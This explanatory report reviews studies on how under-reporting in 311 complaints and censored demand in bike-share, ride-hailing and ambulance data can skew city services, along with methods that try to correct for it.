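New York landlords must heat their buildings from October to May, and tenants without heat or hot water can call 311. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) estimated which buildings should have produced complaints. They trained a model on the heating violations that city inspectors issued from 2013 to 2016, using features such as a building's age, value, ownership and boiler type. The model predicted which of about 140,000 apartment buildings would have a violation the following winter. The table compares these predictions with whether anyone in the building complained.

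| | No complaint | At least one complaint |
|---|---|---|
| No violation predicted | 98,526 buildings | 7,498 buildings |
| Violation predicted | 19,317 buildings | 14,652 buildings |

Kontokosta and colleagues classified the 19,317 buildings with a predicted violation but no complaint as under-reporting, and the 7,498 with a complaint but no predicted violation as over-reporting. Compared with the over-reporting buildings, the under-reporting ones were in neighborhoods with lower rents and incomes, more minority residents and more people with limited English.

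However, the predictions are a weak measure of need. The model predicted violations in 24 percent of buildings, but inspectors had found them in only 5 percent over the three earlier winters, so many of the 19,317 buildings probably had working heat. Property value was one of the model's most important predictors, so its false alarms may be concentrated in low-rent neighborhoods, which would then seem to under-report.

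Another flaw works in the opposite direction. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points out that New York's inspectors mostly visit buildings after a complaint. A cold building whose tenants never call is unlikely to receive a violation, so the model treats similar buildings as sound. The benchmark therefore contains some of the under-reporting it is meant to reveal.

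### Street complaints in Kansas City

Kansas City, Missouri, has a better benchmark for its streets, because the city scores the pavement on each segment from 0 to 100 by visual inspection. Kontokosta and Hong used the scores for 29,884 segments. They divided the city into squares 500 meters wide and calculated how many street complaints each should have produced from 2014 to 2017:

expected complaints = citywide rate × (100 − pavement score) / 100 × street length × number of parcels

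Parcels are individual properties and stand in for households. A square under-reports if its actual complaints fall below the expected number.

| | Under-reporting | Over-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of squares | 407 | 583 |
| Average pavement score | 48 | 68 |
| Satisfaction with street maintenance (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 2.91 |
| Median income | $35,626 | $76,768 |
| White residents | 34% | 80% |
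| Pothole complaints per square, 2017 | 2.51 | 3.10 |
| Potholes fixed per square, 2017 | 2.40 | 2.91 |
| Median time from complaint to repair | 4 days | 4 days |

Residents of the under-reporting squares had worse streets and were less satisfied with them, so contentment does not explain their silence. (The paper gives their pavement score as 48 in one place and 43 in another.)

The size of the gap depends heavily on the formula. Over-reporting squares had only 24 percent more pothole complaints than under-reporting ones, but the difference becomes tenfold after dividing by street length and number of parcels. The formula multiplies these two quantities, so it predicts four times as many complaints in a square with twice as much street and twice as many parcels. If complaints rise more slowly than that, the formula will wrongly classify some dense, older neighborhoods as under-reporting.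 It also assumes that complaints rise in direct proportion to how far the pavement score falls below its maximum.

The pattern holds for only some kinds of problems. Property conditions made up a larger share of complaints in poorer neighborhoods, while street problems made up a larger share in richer ones. Kontokosta and Hong conclude that residents of poorer areas use 311 for their most serious problems and don't report lesser ones.

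They also calculated how different rules would distribute pothole repairs. If the city followed complaints alone, the poorest quarter of neighborhoods would get 25 percent of repairs, compared with 33 percent if it followed pavement scores. Actual repairs in 2017 followed neither rule's hypothetical split: the richest quarter had the fewest potholes fixed per mile, and the middle two quarters had the most. The equal four-day repair times are less reassuring, because they are measured only from when someone complains.

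### Inspections that do not follow complaints

*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) used inspections as a benchmark for more kinds of problems. It combined 9.6 million New York 311 reports from 2021 to 2023 with about 1 million inspection ratings, including those for streets, parks and rodent infestations.

To avoid the flaw in the heating study, Balachandar and colleagues removed inspections that probably followed a complaint. The city's rodent data do not give the reason for each visit, so the researchers kept only inspections made in a week when inspectors also visited many other buildings in the same census tract, which suggests a scheduled sweep of whole blocks.

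Their model estimates the condition of each tract and the chance that residents report a problem given that condition. At the same level of need, residents reported more problems in tracts with higher incomes, more college graduates, more white residents, older residents or a denser population. Residents also reported more in tracts in worse condition, so the reports contain information about need. But predictions based on both sources correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspection ratings as predictions based on reports alone.

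Inspections cover only 5 of the 139 types of complaint in the data. For the other 134, the model relies on patterns learned from other types, but residents who readily report potholes may not report noise as readily. An agency that wants to know about one of those 134 types needs either new inspections or a method that works without them.

### What duplicate reports reveal

A count of distinct problems cannot separate how often problems occur from how often people report them. Liu and colleagues developed a method that separates the two by using duplicate reports of the same problem. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and the later ones show how readily people report it.

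The method starts the clock at the first report of each incident. It stops the clock when the city inspects or starts work, or after a fixed maximum period, which is 100 days in the main analysis. The reporting rate is then

reporting rate = duplicate reports / total days observed

with both figures added up over all incidents of the same type. If people report at a constant rate, the average delay before the first report is 1 divided by that rate.

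Suppose residents of districts A and B each report 20 fallen branches, so a count of reported branches shows no difference between the districts. Each branch stays under observation for 10 days after the first report, which gives 200 incident-days per district. If A's branches produce 40 duplicate reports, the reporting rate is 40 / 200 = 0.2 per day, and the average reporting delay is 5 days. If B's produce 10, the rate is 0.05 per day and the average delay is 20 days.

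Leaving out the first report is essential because every incident in the data has one, however reluctant residents are to report. Including it would give rates of 60 / 200 = 0.3 in A and 30 / 200 = 0.15 in B, shrinking a fourfold difference to a twofold one.

The validity of the estimate also depends on how the end of the observation period is chosen. The city may inspect sooner when it has received more reports, but Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate remains valid if the end time depends only on reports already made. Ending the period just before the second report would break this rule, and the number of duplicates would always be zero.

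### Reporting delays in New York

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, which they filtered to 81,638 distinct incidents. They used a regression to estimate how the reporting rate varies with the type of problem, the condition of the tree, the risk that inspectors assigned, and the location. The table shows the estimated average delay before the first report for a tree of average size.

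| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People report hazards much sooner than root problems, which are often underground and hard to see. Estimated reporting delays are about twice as long in Queens as in Manhattan, and this ratio is the same for every type of problem because the model applies the same borough effect to all of them. Neighborhoods differ more than boroughs do, and some report problems three times as quickly as others.

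To study social differences, Liu and colleagues added one neighborhood characteristic at a time to the regression. The next table gives the change in reporting rate for a one-standard-deviation increase in each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Change in reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Population density | +8% |
| Median house value | +7% |
| White residents | +6% |
| Renters | +6% |
| Income per person | +5% |
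| College graduates | +4% |
| Hispanic residents | +3% |
| Residents in poverty | No clear difference |
| Median age | −3% |
| Residents without a high school diploma | −3% |
| Black residents | −4% |
| Families | −8% |

Most of these results fit the view that advantaged neighborhoods report faster, but areas with more renters or Hispanic residents also report faster, and poverty has no clear association with reporting speed. Density does not seem to explain the result for renters, although they often live in dense areas where more people pass each tree. Adding density to a regression with several other characteristics did not substantially change their coefficients.

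Each of these associations is also small compared with the threefold differences between neighborhoods. An agency that used income or race to guess where people report slowly would get many places wrong.

Census tracts with higher reporting rates, as estimated by this method, had slightly fewer reported incidents per tree, so using incidents per tree to measure reporting would rank many tracts incorrectly.

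### Chicago and a test against a storm

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 949,352 requests to Chicago's transportation and water departments from 2019 to 2022. Residents again reported urgent problems fastest, especially open fire hydrants. As in New York, denser areas reported faster and areas with more Black residents reported more slowly, but some other social characteristics had a different relationship with reporting.

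The delays are estimates, because nobody records when a branch falls on an ordinary day. Liu and colleagues checked them using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York around noon on August 4, 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. They treated noon as the time of the damage and compared the actual delays over the next ten days with their model's estimates. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by estimated delay, the correlation between the groups' average estimated and actual delays was 0.88.

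For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. This is partly unavoidable because chance determines when someone walks past a particular tree. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing neighborhoods or types of problem, but not for estimating when a single branch fell. People may also report differently after a storm, when the city is asking them to report damage.

### From the damage to the repair

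Residents care about the total time until a problem is fixed, which includes the delay before anyone reports it. For tree problems in the highest risk category, Liu and colleagues added the estimated reporting delay to the recorded inspection and repair times. The median total was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens.

Slow reporting explains only part of this gap. In the Bronx, people reported the highest-risk problems quickly, but the city took a long time to resolve them. Liu and colleagues calculate that cutting inspection and repair to one day each in Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island would bring their total delays close to Brooklyn's. The other boroughs would also need faster reporting to match Manhattan. A study therefore has to measure both reporting and response times to capture the full delay.

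### Conditions for using duplicates

The method requires a city to record which reports concern the same problem. New York's parks department does this only for requests it inspects, which were 63 percent of the total. The reports must also be independent. Five calls from one resident do not show that five people noticed the problem, so Liu and colleagues used anonymized caller details to remove repeat calls where possible.

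The method also assumes that people are as likely to report a problem after the first report as before it. This may not hold if residents see that officials have marked a tree, or assume that somebody else has called. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by letting some incidents produce only one report. They estimate that about two-thirds of incidents are of this kind, and the delays in the table use the reporting rate for the rest. The model without this allowance gave similar results.

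Reporting delays can look too short when people report some problems of the same type faster than others. Suppose half of a district's damaged trees stand on busy streets, where people report each one an average of 0.5 times a day, and half stand in alleys, where the average is 0.02. If each tree stays damaged for ten days, 99 percent of those on busy streets get at least one report, compared with 18 percent of those in alleys. Most incidents in the data therefore come from busy streets, and an analyst who cannot tell the two groups apart will overestimate how quickly people report damage in the district.

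Duplicate reports are of little use for estimating how quickly people report problems inside homes. If one apartment has bed bugs, only its residents are likely to report them, so there may be no duplicates even if they call right away. When a whole building loses heat, many households notice, but neighbors might agree that one person will call, or organize so that everyone does. The number of duplicates then depends on how neighbors cooperate and no longer measures the delay before the first call.

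### Another approach to heating problems

Boxer and colleagues developed two methods for analyzing heating complaints without relying on violations. They used 1.6 million New York complaints from 2010 to 2018.

The first method estimates how many buildings had a problem that nobody reported. It assumes that a building's physical features, such as its age and depth, determine the chance of a heating problem, while neighborhood characteristics determine the chance p that a household calls if there is one. For a building with u apartments, the chance of at least one call is

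1 − (1 − p)^u

In a neighborhood with average characteristics, the fitted value of p, the chance that any one apartment reports a problem, is about 7.7 percent. At that rate, a problem has a 21 percent chance of being recorded in a building with 3 apartments and a 91 percent chance in a building with 30. Small buildings can therefore seem free of problems only because few people live in them.

The second method covers only buildings with at least one complaint. It uses the dates of the calls and of the city's response to estimate how long each problem lasted, then compares daily calls per apartment among buildings of similar size with problems of similar length.

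Both methods estimate more under-reporting in neighborhoods with higher rents, more elderly residents, more households with children and more speakers of Asian languages with limited English. They estimate less where more residents are Black. In 2017, Kontokosta and colleagues had instead found that under-reporting neighborhoods had lower rents and fewer elderly residents.

The new results do not settle the question. If landlords neglect the same type of building more often in Black neighborhoods, the first method will count the extra problems as greater willingness to call. Boxer and colleagues caution that Black residents tend to live in neighborhoods with larger buildings, and that high-rent buildings may have managers who fix problems without the city's help. The differences in the second method are small, with one standard deviation more Black residents moving a building up by only 1.5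 percentage points in the ranking of similar buildings.

Stronger evidence comes from a Staten Island block group with three large buildings that house only elderly people. The buildings have 265 apartments and physical features that the model associates with heating problems, but residents made only 12 calls in eight winters. The model still estimates the unreported problems from the buildings' features, and nobody measured the temperature.

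### Floods that nobody reported

A flooded street often has flooded streets around it. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) use this pattern in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* to estimate where floods went unreported. If a tract has no flood reports but every tract around it does, it probably flooded too.

Their model first gives each tract a chance of flooding that depends on its neighbors:

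chance of flooding = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(a + bS)))

Here S is the number of neighboring tracts that flooded minus the number that stayed dry. The parameter a reflects how common flooding is, and b reflects how strongly neighboring tracts resemble each other. In the model, the chance that a flooded tract produces a report can depend on characteristics such as income and race. The model assumes that nobody reports a flood that did not happen. Since the true floods are unknown, the model estimates them together with a, b and the reporting rates.

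Suppose a tract's neighbors give it a 90 percent chance of flooding, but nobody there reports a flood. If residents report 30 percent of floods, the chance that the tract flooded is still 86 percent:

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.86

If residents report 80 percent of floods, the lack of reports is stronger evidence that the tract stayed dry, and the chance that it flooded falls to 64 percent. If the chance estimated from neighboring tracts had been only 5 percent and residents reported 30 percent of floods, the lack of reports would lower it to about 4 percent.

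Agostini and colleagues first tested the model on floods simulated on a real map of New York, so they knew which tracts had flooded. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen flooded tract above a dry one. Their model scored 0.14 higher than a Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating values between known locations. This shows that the model can find hidden floods when they follow the pattern it assumes.

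They then applied the model to 311 reports from Hurricane Ida in September 2021. They trained it on reports made in roughly the first four hours, when 177 of 2,221 tracts had reported street flooding, and used it to predict which tracts would report over the following days. In those days 346 tracts reported, and the model predicted them better than the Gaussian process or a count of neighboring tracts that had already reported. An emergency agency could use such predictions to send inspectors before the reports arrive.

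But these are predictions of later reports, so if the model correctly predicts a flood that nobody reports, the test counts the prediction as wrong. The test supports the model but does not directly check whether it finds unreported floods. Agostini and colleagues also found that if the city sent inspectors where the model predicts floods, the residents served would match the city's population more closely than under the alternatives, and non-white and lower-income residents would get better service. This result concerns fairness and does not show that the predictions are accurate, because floods do not necessarily affect every group in proportion to its size.

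The method is weakest when a large area produces no reports. If ten adjacent tracts flood and no residents report it, neighboring tracts provide little evidence of a flood. The model can partly compensate if it has learned that similar tracts seldom report, but it may still underestimate flooding in large areas where people rarely use 311.

Reporting rates were higher in tracts with more white residents and more owner-occupied homes. But areas with more renters reported street tree problems faster, so the groups that under-report can differ by type of problem, even within the same city.

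### Unusual crime records in Mexico City

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, November 2026) compared parts of Mexico City that have similar crime records, even if they are far apart.

The researchers divided 1.86 million records from 2016 to January 2025 among 1,058 hexagonal areas. Each area has a profile of when crimes occur, what types they are and how long people take to report them. A machine-learning model uses these profiles to find the 32 areas most similar to each one. A divergence score then measures how much an area's profile differs from the weighted average of those 32.

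The five areas with the highest scores all had fewer recorded crimes than similar areas. One in Milpa Alta, on the city's southern edge, had 33, compared with an expected 60. Under-reporting could explain the gap, but so could differences in land use, policing or actual crime. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues therefore warn that a high score is not evidence of under-reporting, and they recommend using the scores only to choose areas for further investigation, for example with victim surveys.

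The small number of records is another likely explanation, since the five areas had only 32 to 45 each over about nine years. A profile that spreads 33 crimes over 24 hours will look unusual partly by chance. The study excluded areas with fewer than 30 records to limit this problem, but that also removed places where hardly anyone reports crime. The study would also miss under-reporting shared by a whole group of similar areas, because none of them would stand out.

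### Comparing a dataset with the population

City staff without the data or expertise for these methods can use the Spatial Equity Data Tool, a free website from the Urban Institute, a US research organization. Users upload any table of locations, such as pothole requests or Wi-Fi hotspots, and the tool compares it with census data. According to Planning Magazine, planners in Baltimore have used it to evaluate road resurfacing.

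The tool calculates a geographic score and a demographic score. The geographic score is an area's share of the uploaded records minus its share of the population, or of a group the user chooses, such as older people or people without internet access. The demographic score shows whether the records come from places where a group is over- or underrepresented.

The Urban Institute's *Spatial Equity Data Tool Algorithm* gives an example of a city with two tracts of equal population. One is 20 percent Black and the other 40 percent, so the city is 30 percent Black. If 80 percent of the records are from the first tract, the expected Black share is

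(0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 24%

The score is 24 − 30 = −6, meaning that Black residents are underrepresented by 6 percentage points.

This does not prove that the records are biased. The score would also be −6 if the first tract had 80 of the city's 100 potholes and its residents reported at the same rate as everyone else. The records would then correctly show where repairs are needed, and adjusting them to match the population would send crews to the wrong tract.

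Records can also be unfair when the score is zero. Suppose the first tract has 20 potholes and residents report 80 percent of them, while the second has 80 potholes and residents report 20 percent. Each tract produces 16 reports, or half of the total, which matches its half of the population even though the second has four times as many potholes.

The tool also marks which scores are statistically significant, but this test accounts only for sampling error in the census figures. A significant score means the difference from the population is probably real, but the cause could be reporting, need or the purpose of a program. The Urban Institute's *Interpreting the Results* explains, for example, that a city may put Wi-Fi hotspots downtown to serve tourists, and that traffic may be a better baseline than population for pothole requests. The website has no traffic data, but users with programming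 skills can add their own baseline.

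## Tests of transport and ambulance planning on historical data

Bike-share, ride-hailing and ambulance services have to decide every day, or even every hour, where to put their vehicles. Usually, a model forecasts how many people in each zone will want a vehicle in the coming hour, and the operator moves vehicles to match. Researchers can test such forecasts without changing the service by training a model on older records, using it to predict a later period, and comparing the predictions with what the service recorded.

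### Demand that an empty station hides

Suppose a bike-share station starts the morning with two bikes. It can record at most two departures until someone returns a bike, even if ten people come. The other eight people are censored demand, which leaves no record because no vehicle was available. *How does Bike Absence Influence Mode Shifts Among Dockless Bike-Sharing Users?* (2025) notes that they may walk to another pickup point or give up on cycling.

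Planning from recorded departures repeats the shortage. If a second station also attracts ten people but starts with ten bikes, it records ten departures. An operator who stocks each station with its average number of departures will again deliver two bikes to the first and ten to the second. The forecast of two departures for the first station will look accurate on most mornings. Its allocation can even shrink, because a rainy day with one rider lowers the average and busy days can't raise it above two.

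*Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) estimated demand for shared e-scooters in Berlin during the evening peak. Scooter shortages appeared to be more frequent in moderately popular areas, generally away from the city center, perhaps because operators did not move scooters back to the suburbs. If shortages were more frequent in those areas, trip counts understate demand more there than in the center.

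### Estimating the missing riders

The simplest correction divides the number of trips by the share of time when a bike was available. If the station's two bikes are gone by 7:12, it has bikes for a fifth of the hour from 7 to 8, so two departures become an estimated ten. This method assumes that riders arrive at a steady rate, and it doesn't work for a station that was empty all hour.

*Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (Gammelli, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) instead changes how a model learns from each record. The model treats the number of departures from a station as the exact demand if bikes were left over, and as a minimum if the station ran out. Elzayn and colleagues' policing algorithm handles capped crime counts in a similar way.

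Suppose the number of riders follows a Poisson distribution and a station runs out after two riders. An ordinary model uses the chance of exactly two riders, which is 27 percent if average demand is 2 and 0.2 percent if it is 10, so it would almost rule out an average of 10. A model that accounts for the station running out uses the chance of at least two riders, which is 59 percent with an average of 2 and almost 100 percent with an average of 10. An average of 10 would therefore be quite plausible under this model.

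An average of 20 would be just as plausible, so the empty station alone cannot show how many riders it missed. Gammelli and colleagues estimate the missing demand with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes demand is similar at similar times. This works best if the station sometimes has bikes to spare. If it runs out every weekday morning, there are few comparable mornings on which to base the estimate.

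Riders who find a station empty and walk to another can also be counted twice. Suppose ten people come to station A, which has two bikes, and the other eight walk to station B, where five more people want bikes. B records 13 departures. If an analyst corrects A's demand to ten and leaves B's at 13, the total is 23, although only 15 people wanted a bike.

Correcting demand estimates for bike shortages can make them less accurate if the correction ignores riders who go to another hub. *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) tested this using recorded trips at four New York bike hubs. Because true demand at real stations is unknown, the study treated the recorded trips as the truth, simulated shortages, and moved the unserved riders to other hubs. A model that corrected for shortages but ignored this movement estimated demand in the training period less accurately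 than a model with no correction. A model that accounted for the movement did better.

*Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (Paul, Flynn and Overney, 2023) includes walking in its model of scooter demand in Providence, Rhode Island. The model assumes that each rider takes the nearest scooter within the distance they are willing to walk, or leaves if there is none. An algorithm estimates where each rider probably started, updates the demand estimate for each area accordingly, and repeats. By default, 70 percent of riders consider only scooters in their own 400-meter square, and nobody walks more than a kilometer. City planners can change both settings, which may change the demand estimates.

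Providence had reason to want such estimates because it required each operator to make at least 5 percent of its trips in each of five regions, and operators often fell short. The city could not tell from trip counts whether those regions had too few scooters or too little demand. Scooters were consistently available around Brown University in the east, but availability varied more in the south, so trip counts there were a less reliable guide to demand.

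### Ride-hailing forecasts in Chicago

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, studied a different error, in which a model underpredicts even recorded trips. They used Chicago's records of trips with companies such as Uber and Lyft from November 2018 to December 2019. They divided the study area into 175 one-kilometer squares, 73 of which had a Black majority, and predicted each hour's trips from those of the previous six hours. They used the last 124 days for testing.

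Their fairness measure starts with the percentage error in each square and hour:

percentage error = (actual trips − predicted trips) / actual trips

A positive error means the model predicted too few trips. If the operator sent one car for each predicted trip, an error of 30 percent would leave 30 percent of riders without a car. The fairness gap is the average error in majority-Black squares minus the average elsewhere.

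Zheng and colleagues compared a standard neural network with one of their own, which gives more weight to neighboring squares with similar demographics. They then added a penalty to the quantity that each model minimizes during training:

total loss = accuracy loss + weight × fairness loss

The fairness loss grows when percentage errors rise or fall as the Black share of the population increases. The table shows the results without the fairness loss and with the largest weight tested for it.

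| Model | Average error, majority-Black squares | Average error, other squares | Gap in percentage points | Average miss, trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +35.0% | −1.1% | 36.1 | 6.36 |
| Standard with penalty | +5.2% | −3.2% | 8.4 | 6.37 |
| New | +23.5% | −3.7% | 27.2 | 6.28 |
| New with penalty | +12.4% | +1.2% | 11.1 | 6.23 |

The penalty barely changed overall accuracy. It raised the standard model's average miss by 0.2 percent and slightly lowered the new model's. The average size of the standard model's percentage errors rose from 43 to 45 percent. With the penalty, the standard model also predicted too many trips in majority-Black squares after 6 p.m., so errors at different times of day can cancel out and leave a small average error.

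The comparison depends heavily on the measure used. The standard model was off by an average of 1.8 trips per hour in majority-Black squares and 9.6 elsewhere, because the other squares include downtown, where most trips start. A city that compared only these figures would conclude that the model worked better for Black neighborhoods.

Percentage errors can also mislead when there are few trips. If a square alternates between no trips and two, a constant forecast of one is right on average. But the measure leaves out hours with no trips to avoid dividing by zero, so the forecast appears to be 50 percent too low. Training a model to minimize percentage errors can add to the gap by pushing forecasts down where trips are few. When two trips occur, for example, a forecast of zero is off by 100 percent, while a forecast of six is off by 200 percent. Zheng and colleagues give a similar explanation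 for underprediction in low-demand areas. Part of the 36-point gap may therefore come from how they trained and scored the model.

The standard model also served Black neighborhoods poorly when its errors were measured in trips rather than percentages. In majority-Black squares, its average error was larger than that of ARIMA, a much older forecasting method, which was off by 1.4 trips. The standard model was more accurate across the city as a whole, so an operator that chose between the two by overall accuracy would have gotten worse forecasts for those squares.

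Zheng and colleagues treat recorded trips as demand, so their results leave out people who wanted a ride but could not get one. They also use only trips that started between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., which excludes a night worker's ride home at 5 a.m.

### Forecasts for new bike-share stations

New bike-share stations have no past trips, so planners have to predict demand from the surroundings and from similar stations. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (Zhao and Luo, 2026) reports that the richest fifth of Manhattan neighborhoods has 22.8 stations per 10,000 residents and the poorest fifth has 6.3. A model trained on the existing stations may therefore predict too little demand in poorer areas because they have few stations.

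Zhao and Luo trained a model on 746 existing New York stations and tested it on 312 that opened from 2021 to 2023. They ran a similar test in Seattle. During training, they repeatedly hid the trip history of 15 percent of the existing stations so the model would learn to predict demand without it. They also penalized the model for differences in predicted demand per resident between richer and poorer areas.

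The model's predictions for New York were off by an average of 2.23 trips per hour, compared with 2.65 for the most accurate earlier method. On Zhao and Luo's scale, the gap in predicted demand per resident was 1.14, compared with 1.71 for the fairest earlier method. Without the penalty, their model's gap was 1.93. The penalty changed the average error by about 2 percent, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the error rose or fell.

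This penalty has a different aim from the one in Chicago. Zheng and colleagues want predictions to be equally accurate, while Zhao and Luo want them to be equally high per resident. The second aim makes sense if poorer areas have as much demand as richer ones but the trip records don't show it. If people in some areas really want fewer bikes, the penalty makes the forecast wrong.

A model with a small fairness gap by one measure can have a large gap by another, such as the size of its errors in different areas. In a smaller New York test with 16 new stations, the average error on a normalized scale was 0.34 at the six stations in higher-income areas, 0.59 at three stations just below the median income, and 0.72 at two in poorer areas. It was 1.59 at the five stations in areas without income data. These groups are too small to establish a pattern.

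Zhao and Luo then ranked New York's possible sites by predicted demand alone. Lower-income areas had 52 percent of the candidates but only 2 of the top 10. Adding a fixed bonus to the score of every lower-income site raised that number to 6. In the test with 16 stations, 10 of which were in lower-income areas, the same bonus gave lower-income sites all of the top 10 places. The share of stations in poorer areas therefore depends heavily on the size of the bonus, and better forecasting cannot settle that political choice.

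### Rewriting bike records in Chattanooga

In *Fairguard*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2023) corrected the records before a model was trained on them. They used 677,123 trips from 42 bike stations in Chattanooga, Tennessee, between 2012 and 2021, and first measured how bike use related to neighborhood characteristics.

The correlation over time between household income and bike use fell from 0.144 in February 2017 to 0.01 in April. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single correction for the whole period would miss such month-to-month changes. However, both correlations are weak, and the researchers estimated income by drawing straight lines between census figures. Each station's income figure therefore rises or falls steadily within a month, so the correlation mostly reflects whether ridership was going up or down.

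Comparing different stations at the same hour is more informative, and the correlation across stations also varied by month and hour. Fairguard checks this correlation for each hour and, if it is stronger than 0.1 in either direction, replaces the recorded demand with new numbers that have the same average and spread but zero correlation. For income, it changed 70 percent of the hours and moved the average correlation from −0.150 to −0.025. For the share of households on public assistance, it changed 97 percent of the hours, but the average correlation fell only from 0.125 to 0.121.

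On average, bike use was slightly higher at stations in poorer areas. Removing this correlation with income therefore lowers the demand figures for poorer areas and raises them for richer ones, and an operator who followed the adjusted figures would move bikes from poorer areas to richer ones. The correlation could reflect a real need for cheap transport, although Zhao and colleagues treat any correlation with income as a sign of unfairness.

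A second part of Fairguard adjusts the forecasts to limit errors at a chosen group of protected stations. Zhao and colleagues tested it with four types of neural network and four fairness rules. Of the 16 combinations, errors at the protected stations fell in 11, and overall errors rose in 10. In one of the better cases, the error at protected stations fell by 8 percent while the overall error rose by 4 percent.

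### Equal error and equal service

Forecasts can be equally accurate everywhere while the service remains very unequal. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts want a ride between five and six. A ride company has 80 cars near district A and 20 near district B, so it records 80 trips in A and 20 in B. A model trained on these records predicts 80 and 20 for the following week, the company sends that many cars, and the new records match the forecast exactly in both districts. But 80 percent of the people who want a ride in A get one, compared with only 20 percent in B.

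A penalty for unequal errors, like the one in Chicago, would correct nothing. A penalty for unequal demand per resident would raise the forecast for B, even if only 20 people there wanted a ride. Trip records alone cannot distinguish that case from one in which more people wanted rides, which is another form of the benchmark problem.

A test on past records cannot account for trips that were never recorded. If a better model correctly predicted 100 riders in B, the test would count 80 of them as errors, just as the Hurricane Ida test penalized correct predictions of unreported floods. Researchers can avoid this by simulating a shortage, hiding trips they know took place, but the results apply to real shortages only if riders behave as the simulation assumes.

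Flynn, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time*, suggest using experiments to break the feedback loops that such gaps create. An operator could place extra vehicles in some areas with few recorded trips and observe whether people use them. The operator would probably lose some trips elsewhere during the trial, but it would learn about demand that historical data cannot show.

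Even with a perfect forecast, the operator still decides where to send a limited number of vehicles. Paul and colleagues note that scooter companies would rather place scooters where they sit idle the least than serve the whole city.

### Where ambulances wait

Ambulance services also forecast emergencies and then allocate ambulances. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2020) describes models that predict emergencies from past incidents, weather, traffic and road layout. Dispatchers generally send the nearest free ambulance to a call, so planners have most influence over where ambulances wait between calls.

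Planners often choose these locations to maximize ambulance coverage, the share of demand that an ambulance can reach within a time limit. (This is unrelated to the coverage of a data source.) A classic model finds the locations that cover the most demand with a fixed number of stations. Later models allow for busy ambulances, for example by maximizing the demand that two stations can reach. Planners may instead minimize the average response time.

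Both kinds of objective can leave the same people waiting longer every time. Suppose a town has one ambulance and gets 100 calls a week, 90 from the center and 10 from the edge. The ambulance takes 4 minutes to reach calls in the area where it is stationed and 20 minutes to reach calls in the other area.

| Ambulance waits in | Calls reached within 15 minutes | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
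| Center | 90% | 5.6 minutes |
| Edge | 10% | 18.4 minutes |

Both measures favor the center and will do so every week, so residents of the edge always wait 20 minutes. Under the coverage objective, a 40-minute wait would count the same as a 20-minute one because both are over the limit.

### Taking turns in Utrecht

In *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare* (2021), Lodi, Olivier and colleagues reduce this inequality by moving ambulances between bases from day to day. If a service can cover only two of three zones at once, it can leave a different zone uncovered each day, so that each is covered on two days out of three. They prove that taking turns has no advantage when planners can divide a resource freely and its benefits are proportional to the amount. Taking turns helps with ambulances because planners cannot divide one ambulance between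 two bases at the same time.

The method was tested on a map of Utrecht in the Netherlands with 217 zones, 18 bases and 19 ambulances. A zone counts as covered if enough ambulances can reach it within 15 minutes. The number required ranges from one to four, depending on the zone's population density. The algorithm plans 30 days at a time. It minimizes the difference in covered days between the most and least covered zones, while keeping a minimum share of zones covered every day.

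That minimum matters because a fixed plan covering 95 percent of zones could leave the same ten zones uncovered all month. The table shows the results of taking turns when the service can move any number of ambulances.

| Minimum share of zones covered each day | Covered days in the worst-off zone, out of 30 | Average share of zones covered |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22 | 95.4% |
| 90% | 23 | 92.0% |
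| 85% | 25 | 90.5% |

With the 95 percent minimum, the worst-off zone is covered on 22 of the 30 days. Covering that zone on three more days lowers average coverage by about five percentage points. The best-off zone is covered on all 30 days in every plan, so the worst-off zone's disadvantage shrinks but does not disappear.

To cover the worst-off zone on 22 days, the service must also be able to move about 40 percent of its ambulances to a different base each day. With a limit of 30 percent on these moves, the best plan the algorithm found within 20 minutes covered that zone on only 15 days. With a limit of 20 percent or less, it found no plan in that time.

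Rotating coverage among zones equalizes risk over a month, but it doesn't help someone who has a heart attack on a day when their zone is uncovered. The method also compares zones rather than people, so a zone with few residents counts as much as a crowded one.

### What the models assume about emergency calls

The Utrecht test bases each zone's need on population density and uses no call records, so gaps in those records do not affect it. But it does not account for differences in health, and a district with many older people may need more ambulances than others of the same density.

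Other models depend directly on calls. In *Ambulance Allocation for Patient-Centered Care*, Stratman, Boutilier and Albert (2025) model where to station ambulances that can treat some patients without taking them to an emergency department. The model takes the rate at which patients arise in each location as given and maximizes the number who avoid an unnecessary hospital trip. Planners can add a fairness requirement, but it is optional. If a planner estimated the rates from calls, and half of a district's emergencies never led to a call, the district would have half its proper weight.

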